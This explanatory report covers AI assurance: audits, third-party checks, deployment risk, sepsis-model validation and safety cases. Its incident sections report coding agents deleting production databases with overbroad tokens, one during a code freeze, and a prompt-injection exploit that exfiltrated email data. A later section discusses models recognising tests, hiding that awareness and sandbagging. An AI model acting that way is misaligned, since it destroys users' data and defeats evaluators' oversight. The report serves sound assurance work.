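# Assurance for deployed AI: audits, certification and incident reporting

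## Models, deployed systems and assurance

AI assurance is the process of giving people well-founded confidence in a claim about an AI system, or about the organisation that builds or runs it. The term comes from accountancy, where an independent firm examines a company's books so that investors do not have to rely on the company's own account, and it spread to cybersecurity and quality management before it was applied to AI. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the result to the people deciding whether to rely on the system.

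### The model and what surrounds it

Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent on its customer-service page and lets it issue refunds. The model is the trained AI itself, which on its own takes in text and produces text but cannot send payments. The deployed system is the model plus everything the shop has added: written instructions (refund within 30 days, pass anything over £100 to a person), a connection to the order database, permission to send payments, a filter for manipulative messages, and the staff who take over difficult cases. The company that trained the model is the developer and the shop is the deployer, though one company can be both.

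The deploying organisation needs examining too, including who at the shop can raise the £100 limit and whether anyone reads the complaints. A hundred shops might use the same model and cite the same test results, but one that set no limit would run a very different risk from the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, calls it an "abstraction error" to examine one part in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole. It traces risk to the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. Dave Garland, a property-technology investor, made the same complaint in an interview for Fathom's *The Missing Layer*. He said vendors rely on the reputation of the model underneath their product, which is like calling a car safe because its engine is reliable when you have built "a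 faulty steering wheel".

Often neither the developer nor the deployer has full knowledge of the system. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, interviewed a few executives in healthcare, finance and property. It concluded that developers mostly do not know which workflows use their models, while deployers answer to customers for a model they cannot inspect. The sample was small, and Fathom's advocacy may have influenced the conclusion. Still, this gap in knowledge is likely in cases like the refund agent, where the developer never sees the shop's refund policy and the shop never sees how the developer trained the model.

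### Safe, trustworthy, trusted

A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm. It is trustworthy if people would be right to rely on it for a given task, and trusted if they do rely on it. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two, although people often use the words interchangeably in everyday speech.

- **Safe only.** The agent misreads the returns policy a third of the time, but it can only draft recommendations, and a clerk approves every payment. Little harm can follow. The agent's judgement deserves no reliance, and the clerks, who have noticed, give it none.
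- **Trustworthy only.** The agent applies the refund policy correctly almost without fail, so it deserves reliance for that task. It also gives out customers' home addresses to anyone who quotes an order number. The manager finds out and stops using it.
- **Trusted only.** The agent pays fraudsters and turns away honest customers, all in fluent and courteous prose, and the staff stopped checking its decisions months ago.

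*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, distinguishes justified trust, where people trust technology that is trustworthy, from two mismatches. Misplaced trust is trust in untrustworthy technology, and it exposes people to harm. Unjustified mistrust leaves good technology unused because people don't trust it, even though it is trustworthy.

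Both mismatches are plausible at the scale of countries. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026), a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites surveys that find high trust in AI, and often over-reliance, in countries including Malaysia, Vietnam and Morocco, and scepticism or disinterest in others. Surveys of this kind measure trust but cannot show whether the systems deserve it, so a rise in reported trust is not good news in itself. Much of the official writing on assurance also discusses how to get more people to adopt AI, which can easily lead to treating assurance as a way of raising confidence, but a check is worth having only if it can also lower confidence.

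### A claim, a check and someone who relies on it

Accountants describe assurance as a relation between three parties, and CDEI applies this scheme to AI. The responsible party makes a claim, the practitioner checks it, and the assurance user relies on the result. The shop, for example, tells its payment company that the agent will not pay refunds outside the policy. A testing firm examines the agent, and the payment company uses the firm's report to decide whether to process the agent's refunds.

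The accountants' scheme has four further elements, and each can fail separately:

1. The subject matter has to be identifiable and measurable: the agent as the shop configured it on a stated date, with its tools and limits, and not "our AI".
2. There must be suitable criteria, here the written refund policy and a maximum rate of error.
3. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in kind. Ten past refunds are too few. Ten thousand conversations from a different shop are plentiful and mostly irrelevant.
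4. The practitioner must state a conclusion.

If there are no criteria to test against, a testing firm can still offer an opinion, and it may be a good one, but the UK government's guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance."

Even where criteria exist, they can be too narrow. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Carnahan and Phelps (2018) give the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, the pot may pass and the buyer still won't know whether it is safe. The payment company is in much the same position if only the model is tested.

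*Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes between verifying and validating a claim. Verification confirms that the claim is true of events that have already happened or results already obtained, while validation confirms that it is plausible for an intended future use. An auditor can verify that the agent paid no refund above £100 in March. The payment company mainly cares whether the agent will behave as well in the Christmas rush, and the auditor can at most validate the claim that it will.

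### First-, second- and third-party checks

ISO/IEC classifies checks by who performs them. The provider performs first-party checks, as when the shop tests its agent. Someone with a user's interest performs second-party checks, as when the payment company sends its own engineers. A third-party checker is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the shop's behalf and under its control.

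In ISO/IEC terms, a declaration is a provider's own statement that its product meets the requirements, and certification is the same statement made by a third party. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a checker is competent and impartial.

Writers on AI use these words loosely, and "external" causes the most confusion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls auditors external if the company hires them and third-party if it does not. Its third parties include regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "external" in almost the opposite sense, for oversight by people with no contractual tie to the target. In its account, the work of journalists and academics has exposed real weaknesses in AI systems but does not conventionally count as auditing. The classification of regulators also varies, since ISO/IEC lists those who enforce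 consumer-protection rules for products as second parties. Readers can therefore learn little from a company's announcement that its system has passed an "external audit" unless they know who hired the auditor and who controlled the work.

The classes matter because the people who know a system best tend not to be its most credible judges. The shop's engineers can read every log, but working for the shop gives them a reason to judge its product favourably. An outsider has less reason to do so but, as Brundage and colleagues point out, often lacks the access needed to judge the risk. CDEI thinks that the business interests of suppliers and buyers will in many cases leave first- and second-party checks insufficient for justified trust. That is a reason to add a third-party check while keeping the others, since the shop's own staff are best placed to find a fault early and fix it.

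### Why publication is not enough

Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons why the most capable systems need a checker even if companies publish their test results and methods for anyone to examine.

Some of the evidence is confidential for good reason. If the shop published the signals its fraud filter looks for, fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. Developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Firms also withhold evidence to protect commercial secrets, which is a less admirable motive but probably a more common one. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that firms may refuse information even to auditors they have hired, either to protect commercial confidentiality or for fear of exposing their systems to attack.

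Much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that a benchmark "tells you a score", whereas a real evaluation requires first deciding what "good" means in the setting. A shopkeeper who reads that a model scored 94% on a customer-service benchmark cannot tell from the score whether the test included customers who lie.

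Even expert readers can learn only so much from public documents. According to Brundage and colleagues, these documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, or make clear whether its results hold elsewhere and whether the company softened or left out bad findings. This seems the strongest of the arguments, because even an expert cannot recover a result that the company chose not to publish.

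Publication is still useful, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more. They also propose that an independent examiner see the confidential material and publish a conclusion, a remedy from which several of them stand to gain because they work for organisations that test or audit AI. Financial auditors have long worked this way. The public would have to trust the examiner instead of the company, and Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* treats the examiner's own impartiality and competence as a separate problem.

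### Six mechanisms

Institutions have developed several ways of checking claims and keeping them honest. Each answers a different question about the refund agent.

| Mechanism | Question | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Why believe it? | The shop sets out a written argument, with evidence, that the agent is safe enough for this use in this setting. |
| Audit | Is the claim true? | Independent people examine the shop's claims and practices against set criteria. |
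| Certification | Does it meet the standard? | An authorised body formally states that the agent, or the shop's way of managing it, meets a published standard. |
| Incident reporting | What went wrong? | The shop tells others about events in which the agent contributed to harm, and perhaps about near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. |
| Investigation | Why? | Specialists reconstruct how a serious failure came about. |
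| Monitoring | Is it still true? | Someone keeps measuring how the agent behaves after launch. |

Assessments with the same label can differ a good deal. Two audits of the same agent, for example, may support very different degrees of confidence, depending on what the auditors could see and how much of what the shop told them they accepted without checking.

### Who takes part, and what they buy

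Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* maps the people and institutions that AI assurance requires. The map has three basic parts: criteria to assess against, such as standards and codified expectations; the processes, tools and metrics for assessing; and assurance providers, who may be paid firms or independent researchers in universities and civil society. Information has to flow between these parts and reach governments and the communities that AI affects, as well as the companies that buy and deploy it.

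*A Field Guide to the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, published by Resaro, a company that sells assurance, lists more of the groups involved. Legislators, regulators, standards bodies and courts make and interpret the rules. Developers and deployers build and run the systems. Users, unions, advocacy groups and researchers supply complaints, evidence and methods. Insurers and investors can make coverage or funding conditional on checks. The firms that do the checking depend on the other groups. An auditor of the refund agent, for example, needs someone else's standard, the shop's records and a client with a reason to pay.

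The UK government estimated that the country's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, but said that third-party firms made up a relatively small portion of it. *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt's report for Partnership on AI, describes a summit of assurance specialists in Glasgow. Assurers there said that they mostly evaluate systems before deployment. Clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. At one workshop, 52% of participants named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps, though assurance specialists might be expected to think so. Pratt's explanations for the low demand include unclear regulation, worries about exposing proprietary systems, and buyers who do not know what outside assurance can offer.

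Clients buy little monitoring, although Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust models and software and users change their habits. NIST (2026) considers monitoring necessary to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions, to catch unforeseen outputs and drift (a gradual change in behaviour or performance), and to find the unexpected effects of using it in a new setting. NIST also describes the methods and terminology of monitoring as being at an early stage. Clients may buy so little of it partly because nobody can yet tell them what good monitoring consists of.

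Researchers disagree somewhat about where outside checkers should look first. Partnership on AI's white paper says that assurance is most critical at the level of systems. Pratt, writing for the same organisation, suggests that external assurance is perhaps most critical for frontier models, the most capable ones, because some of the harms they might enable are irreversible. Brundage and colleagues also start with the developers, because an improvement there reaches every product built on the model. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different harms. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends largely on the model itself, so checkers should look at its developer. The shop's choice of limits, tools and staff heavily affects whether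 the refund agent pays the wrong people, and even a thorough examination of the developer would not reveal those choices.

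## Why a safe model can make an untrustworthy deployment

A test result describes one configuration of a system, on inputs the testers chose, on the day of the test. Anyone who relies on it in a deployment assumes that the differences between the test and real use don't matter. That assumption can fail in five common ways. The deployed system may have tools, data or permissions that the tested one lacked. Its users and setting may be unlike those in the test. Someone may later change the model, its instructions or the software around it. A failure too rare to appear in a few thousand tests may happen every day in mass use. And the organisation running the system may have bad incentives, too few staff or nobody monitoring it.

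### Tools and permissions that nobody tested

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that runs a platform for rental businesses, with a single request to the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays the founder's account that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a problem with credentials and tried to fix it on its own.

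Railway, the cloud provider, published its side of the story. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the conditions that turned a bad guess into a lost database:

- The agent found a long-lived access token on the user's machine. The token opened everything in the Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project.
- Railway's website holds a deletion for 48 hours so that the customer can undo it. The agent used the interface meant for programs, which deleted at once.
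- The same request made the backups look unavailable.

Railway recovered the database and says the customer has all its data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

Testing Claude Opus 4.6 on coding problems could not have revealed the token or the missing delay. If the token had been limited to staging, the same mistake by the same model would have done PocketOS very little harm. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and to the deletion of backups, and it plans to make the choice of token clearer. Railway has a reputation to protect, but its account is fairly candid about its own part in the incident.

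Other companies have had similar accidents. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit wiped a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives, during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change (Fortune, 2025). The freeze evidently had not removed the agent's permission to change the database. At DataTalks.Club, an agent created duplicates by mistake and, while trying to delete them, also deleted the production database. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* lists the owner's remedies as more backups, daily tests of restoring them and protection against deletion, none of which involved changing the agent.

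Access to data creates a different problem, because an agent can treat text it reads as an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a user's email and documents. Researchers acting as attackers put malicious instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Testers who type questions into a model control everything it reads, but once the model is connected to an inbox, anyone with the address can send it text. The online shop's refund agent faces the same risk from every customer message, and the harm a successful attacker can do depends on what the shop lets the agent see and spend.

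### Users and settings unlike those in the test

The best-documented case involves a much simpler kind of AI used in hospitals. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, kills many hospital patients and is hard to recognise early. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not.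 An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 1,709 of the septic patients, or 67%. About 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the septic patients it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

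Much of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had taken its cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. A model developed that way predicts the sepsis that doctors notice, at the time they notice it, so it is little help with cases they haven't noticed. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on.

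That objection has some force, but Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied between sites far more than chance would explain. The model did worse in the hospitals where a working alarm would have been most useful. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports weaker performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once.

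Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different kind of model and can be tuned to each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version performed better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even at the right setting, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

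Developers of language models often test with prompts written to be difficult, but real users mostly ask other things. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares testing a new model on challenging prompts with replaying real conversations through it. Among 13 categories of behaviour whose rate changed by more than half from one model to the next, replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7, about what guessing would achieve. Thirteen is a small number and OpenAI was judging its own method, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model's score on hard prompts predicts its behaviour in ordinary use well. Hard prompts remain useful for finding out what a determined attacker could do.

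### Changes after the test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it what the company called "overly flattering or agreeable". According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI could not immediately tell why. Its best guess was that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. Combinations are hard to test because their number doubles with each on-off setting, so ten settings make 1,024 configurations.

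A deployment can become untrustworthy without any change to the model. In May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The new version directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A test report on the underlying model would have been just as accurate after the edit, but no one could have used it to predict what users were reading.

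Drift can invalidate a result even when the developer and deployer change nothing. The Smith Institute, a British mathematical consultancy, argues in its *Trustworthy AI series, part three* that organisations should expect drift, and that they should treat retraining as a change that needs its own assurance, with old cases replayed and unusual ones retested. The Institute sells this kind of work, but the GPT-4o episode supports its advice. A developer that changes its product every week cannot afford a full outside examination each time, so someone has to decide which changes are large enough to invalidate an earlier result.

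### Rare failures at scale

Suppose testers put the refund agent through 3,000 conversations and see no failures. How bad could it still be? Let *p* be the chance of failure in one conversation and *n* the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

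(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the shortcut is called the rule of three. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If a large retailer uses the agent for 200,000 conversations a day, a clean test record is compatible with up to 200 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test result doesn't show which, because a clean run is possible at any of these failure rates.

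| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 tests show no failure | Failures a day at 200,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 2 |

Failures occur at these rates. In its work on simulated deployment, OpenAI plots unwanted behaviour in real use on a scale marked at 1, 10 and 100 per 100,000 turns of conversation, the same three rates as in the table. The testers would need 600,000 conversations without a failure, equal to three days of the retailer's traffic, to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day.

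Whether 20 failures a day is tolerable depends on what kind they are. Clumsy apologies don't matter much at that rate, but disclosing a customer's home address probably does.

Agents add a second problem because they work in long sequences of steps, any of which can fail. If a task has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five contains a failed step. For 99% of such tasks to run without a failed step, each step could fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts.

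Both calculations make the strong assumption that conversations fail independently. If the testers made their 3,000 conversations by rewording 30 scenarios, and the agent handles every wording of a scenario alike, they have effectively run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%. Failures in use also cluster. A bad update can break thousands of conversations in an afternoon, and a fraudster who finds a sentence that unlocks refunds will reuse it and share it with others. A failure rate measured on ordinary customers is almost useless for predicting how often the agent will fail when someone is searching for its weak spots.

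Dependence between the 20 steps matters less than one might expect, provided that each step succeeds 99% of the time as part of the sequence. The chance of complete success is then at least 80%, if no two failures ever occur in the same run, and at most 99%, if they always occur together. The 99% figure is the weaker assumption, because testers who tried each step separately gave it clean input, whereas in a real task the seventh step has to work with whatever the sixth produced. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to carry on, sometimes making things worse while trying to repair it. An agent can also notice and correct an error, so that the failed step does not spoil the task. Testers can find out which effect is larger only by running whole tasks from start to finish.

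### The organisation running the system

In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of the next season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. If the reports are right, somebody let an unsupervised agent delete months of work and kept no usable copy. An organisation that did this would be at risk from a careless employee as well as from almost any model.

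Poor oversight usually causes harm more slowly. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. By August 2025, the second version of Epic's model was in 731 hospitals, according to the company, while more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, several years after independent studies had found that it performed poorly. Hospitals have a reason to want such a tool whether or not it works well, because US health authorities judge them partly on their sepsis rates and a vendor's product lets them show that they are doing something.

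Staffing matters because someone has to answer the alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays in a group of three hospitals near Boston. Using the highest relevant score for each patient, as most studies do, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. But clinicians see alerts one at a time, and when the researchers judged the model's predictions separately over the course of each stay, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often let staff mute a patient's alerts for some hours to cope with the false ones. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alerts had silenced later true ones.

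These hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients. At the four health systems that had, it did considerably better on a similar measure, scoring 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. The muting result also comes from a simulation at one hospital group. Still, muting removed most of the model's remaining value without changing the model itself, and a busy ward might make that kind of workflow decision without consulting anyone.

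In *Beyond Safe Models*, a comment piece on the EU's AI Act, Terren (2025) complains that regulators seldom examine this side of a deployment. A multinational with its own lawyers and audit procedures falls into the same risk class as a small recruitment firm using an off-the-shelf tool, although the two differ greatly in their ability to spot and deal with problems. Terren wants assessors to ask about the deployer's incentives and readiness as well as the tool. This is sensible, but a firm's incentives will be much harder to measure than a model's error rate.

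### Models that recognise tests

So far we have assumed that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in real use when given the same input. This is uncertain for current language models, because they can often distinguish tests from real use.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the exchange looked like a genuine request or an assessment. The models distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best, so later releases from these developers are probably better still.

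Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has checked. The records of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

Researchers have often estimated unprompted recognition of tests by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This method is getting less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of spontaneous remarks about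 being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who looked only at the remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often. Donnelly and colleagues also tried several methods of detecting recognition from a model's internal activity, but none was reliable.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In some experiments, researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signs of recognition and its safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Other researchers inserted or deleted remarks about being tested in the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on the answers. OpenAI's alignment researchers have written that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. A model may behave better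 because it is being tested, or worse because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Suppose, as a bad case, that a model recognises half of the 3,000 tests and behaves perfectly in every one it recognises. Only the other 1,500 tests are then evidence about ordinary use, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 2 in 1,000, twice the original bound, or 400 failures a day for the retailer. If the model recognises every test, a clean record provides no bound. Nobody has shown that current models behave this way consistently, but testers cannot rule it out by adding more tests of the same kind, which would help only if the problem were a small sample.

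More realistic tests are the obvious remedy. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated coding job inside an AI company, and the tested models could not reliably tell its records from real ones. OpenAI tests models by replaying past conversations, and reports that models do not seem able to distinguish these from live ones. But past conversations contain no examples of tools that customers have yet to connect, which limits replay as a test of agents. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish each safety result with a measure of how easily the model could recognise the test. Readers could then discount the result, although nobody yet knows by how much.

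### Whether safety belongs to the model

Engineers in other fields debated this long before language models existed. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in aerospace and other industries, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, rather than of any single component. A component can be reliable, in that it does exactly what its specification requires, and still contribute to an accident. Leveson cites the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The jolt of its legs unfolding probably produced a signal that the software mistook for touchdown, causing it to shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as designed. In Leveson's view, accidents come from inadequate control over how the parts interact, so making each part more reliable may not prevent them.

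The PocketOS deletion fits the pattern fairly well. Railway's interface worked as advertised for anyone with a valid token, and the token granted the access it was meant to grant. But the agent itself made a mistake, so the comparison is imperfect.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor brought a similar view to AI in a widely read 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument, which is mainly about misuse, is that whether an output does harm usually depends on its context. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, and the person requesting the text can leave the link out. The model then has no way to distinguish a criminal's request from a marketing department's. It can either write no emails, which would make it useless for much legitimate work, or write them all. Most of the protection therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as filters that scan incoming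 mail. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people think of safety as a model property because it would be convenient if a company could test its model, declare it safe and disclaim responsibility for the rest.

They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the context. They also say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. Agents may have weakened the argument further since 2024, because an agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has seen the entire scheme. A careful criminal can still divide the work among several accounts, so the point about missing context still holds in some cases.

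Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is clearly right, though limited, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that work on models is not useless.

A stronger reason to pay attention to the model is that many deployments share it. A shop that sets its refund limit too high loses only its own money, but if users can get the model to ignore refund limits, all hundred shops that use it have the same weakness, and few of them are equipped to find it. Ezell and colleagues say that faults that stay the same wherever an agent is used can cause "entire classes of incidents". A common precaution, having a second agent check the first, also helps less than a shop expects if both run on the same model, because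 an input that fools one may well fool the other.

Railway's 48-hour delay now protects its customers from mistakes by any agent, but it doesn't protect companies that host their databases elsewhere. A model less inclined to delete things based on a guess would protect its users at every cloud provider, though never with certainty, and only until the next update.

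## Safety cases for a particular use

If safety depends partly on the model and partly on what surrounds it, someone has to argue that the two together are safe enough. Engineers in several dangerous industries do this in a safety case. The UK military defines a safety case, in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A good case for one use therefore proves little about another. For example, an aircraft with a sound case for patrolling the North Sea might have no case for refuelling in mid-air over a desert.

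### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case begins with a top claim and a description of the setting in which it should hold. The writer breaks the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps breaking these down until a test result, a record or an inspection can support each one directly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a common notation for this called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which arguments are the inferences that link evidence to claims and claims to one another. The writer also records every assumption, so that somebody can check later whether it still holds.

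Specialists call a doubt that would defeat a step in the argument a "defeater". Suppose a hospital claims that an AI tool lists patients' drugs correctly, and its evidence is 500 drafts that a pharmacist checked. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a ward's own file of drafts that listed the wrong drug. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the pharmacist may have compared the drafts with the doctors' notes and never opened the drug charts. An undercutting defeater weakens the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound. The inference would be weak if the pharmacist checked carefully but all 500 patients were children, and the hospital wants to use the tool for adults.

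### From reactors to oil platforms

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. A British licensing law of 1965 required nuclear operators to produce them. Most other British workplaces followed detailed rules, which the authorities tended to write after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead and left organisations to work out how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, but they became a common way to show compliance.

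On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry, recommended that offshore operators produce safety cases. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Cullen described a safety case as how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". The regulator also reads the safety case, and Cullen wanted the operator and regulator to keep discussing it. But the operator has to be convinced first, because it runs the platform and its staff would die in a fire.

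### A hospital that drafts discharge summaries with AI

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's GP what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. The tool reads the electronic patient record and writes a draft, which a doctor edits and signs. The top claim might be that these summaries are no more likely to harm patients than those doctors write unaided. The claim would apply only to a named version of the tool, used on this hospital's adult medical wards, that suggests no diagnoses, orders no tests and sends nothing without a signature.

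| Sub-claim | What the developer can show | What only the hospital can show | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts rarely contain a dangerous error | Rates of errors and omissions on test records | The same rates on its own patients' records | The test records were tidier than the wards' |
| The tool sees the whole record of the right patient | The connection works with a standard record system | Drug charts, allergies and late blood results all reach the tool | One ward still keeps paper drug charts |
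| Doctors catch the errors that remain | Each line of a draft links to its source | How many planted errors its doctors find in practice drafts on a normal shift | Doctors sign a batch of drafts at the end of the day without reading them |
| Staff know the tool's limits | Training material | Everyone who signs summaries has had the training | Agency doctors start before they have had any |
| The wards can manage without the tool | A way to switch it off, and notice of outages | Staff still have the time and skill to write summaries themselves | The hospital has already cut that time from the rota |

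The developer's tests bear mainly on the first sub-claim, and even there they suffer from the limits on testing described earlier. The third matters just as much. If the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, 2% of drafts contain a serious drug error and doctors catch 90% of those, the number of bad summaries that reach GPs in a year is

20,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9) = 40

Now suppose the developer releases a better model that makes half as many errors. Doctors see fewer mistakes, check less carefully, and catch only 70% of them. The number of bad summaries rises to 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 60, so the deployed system has become worse even though the model has improved. These figures are invented, but NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists overreliance by users among the risks. The hospital therefore needs to measure the catch rate again whenever the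 model changes. Some errors will also be much harder to catch than others. A doctor may notice a strange dose but miss an omitted allergy, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

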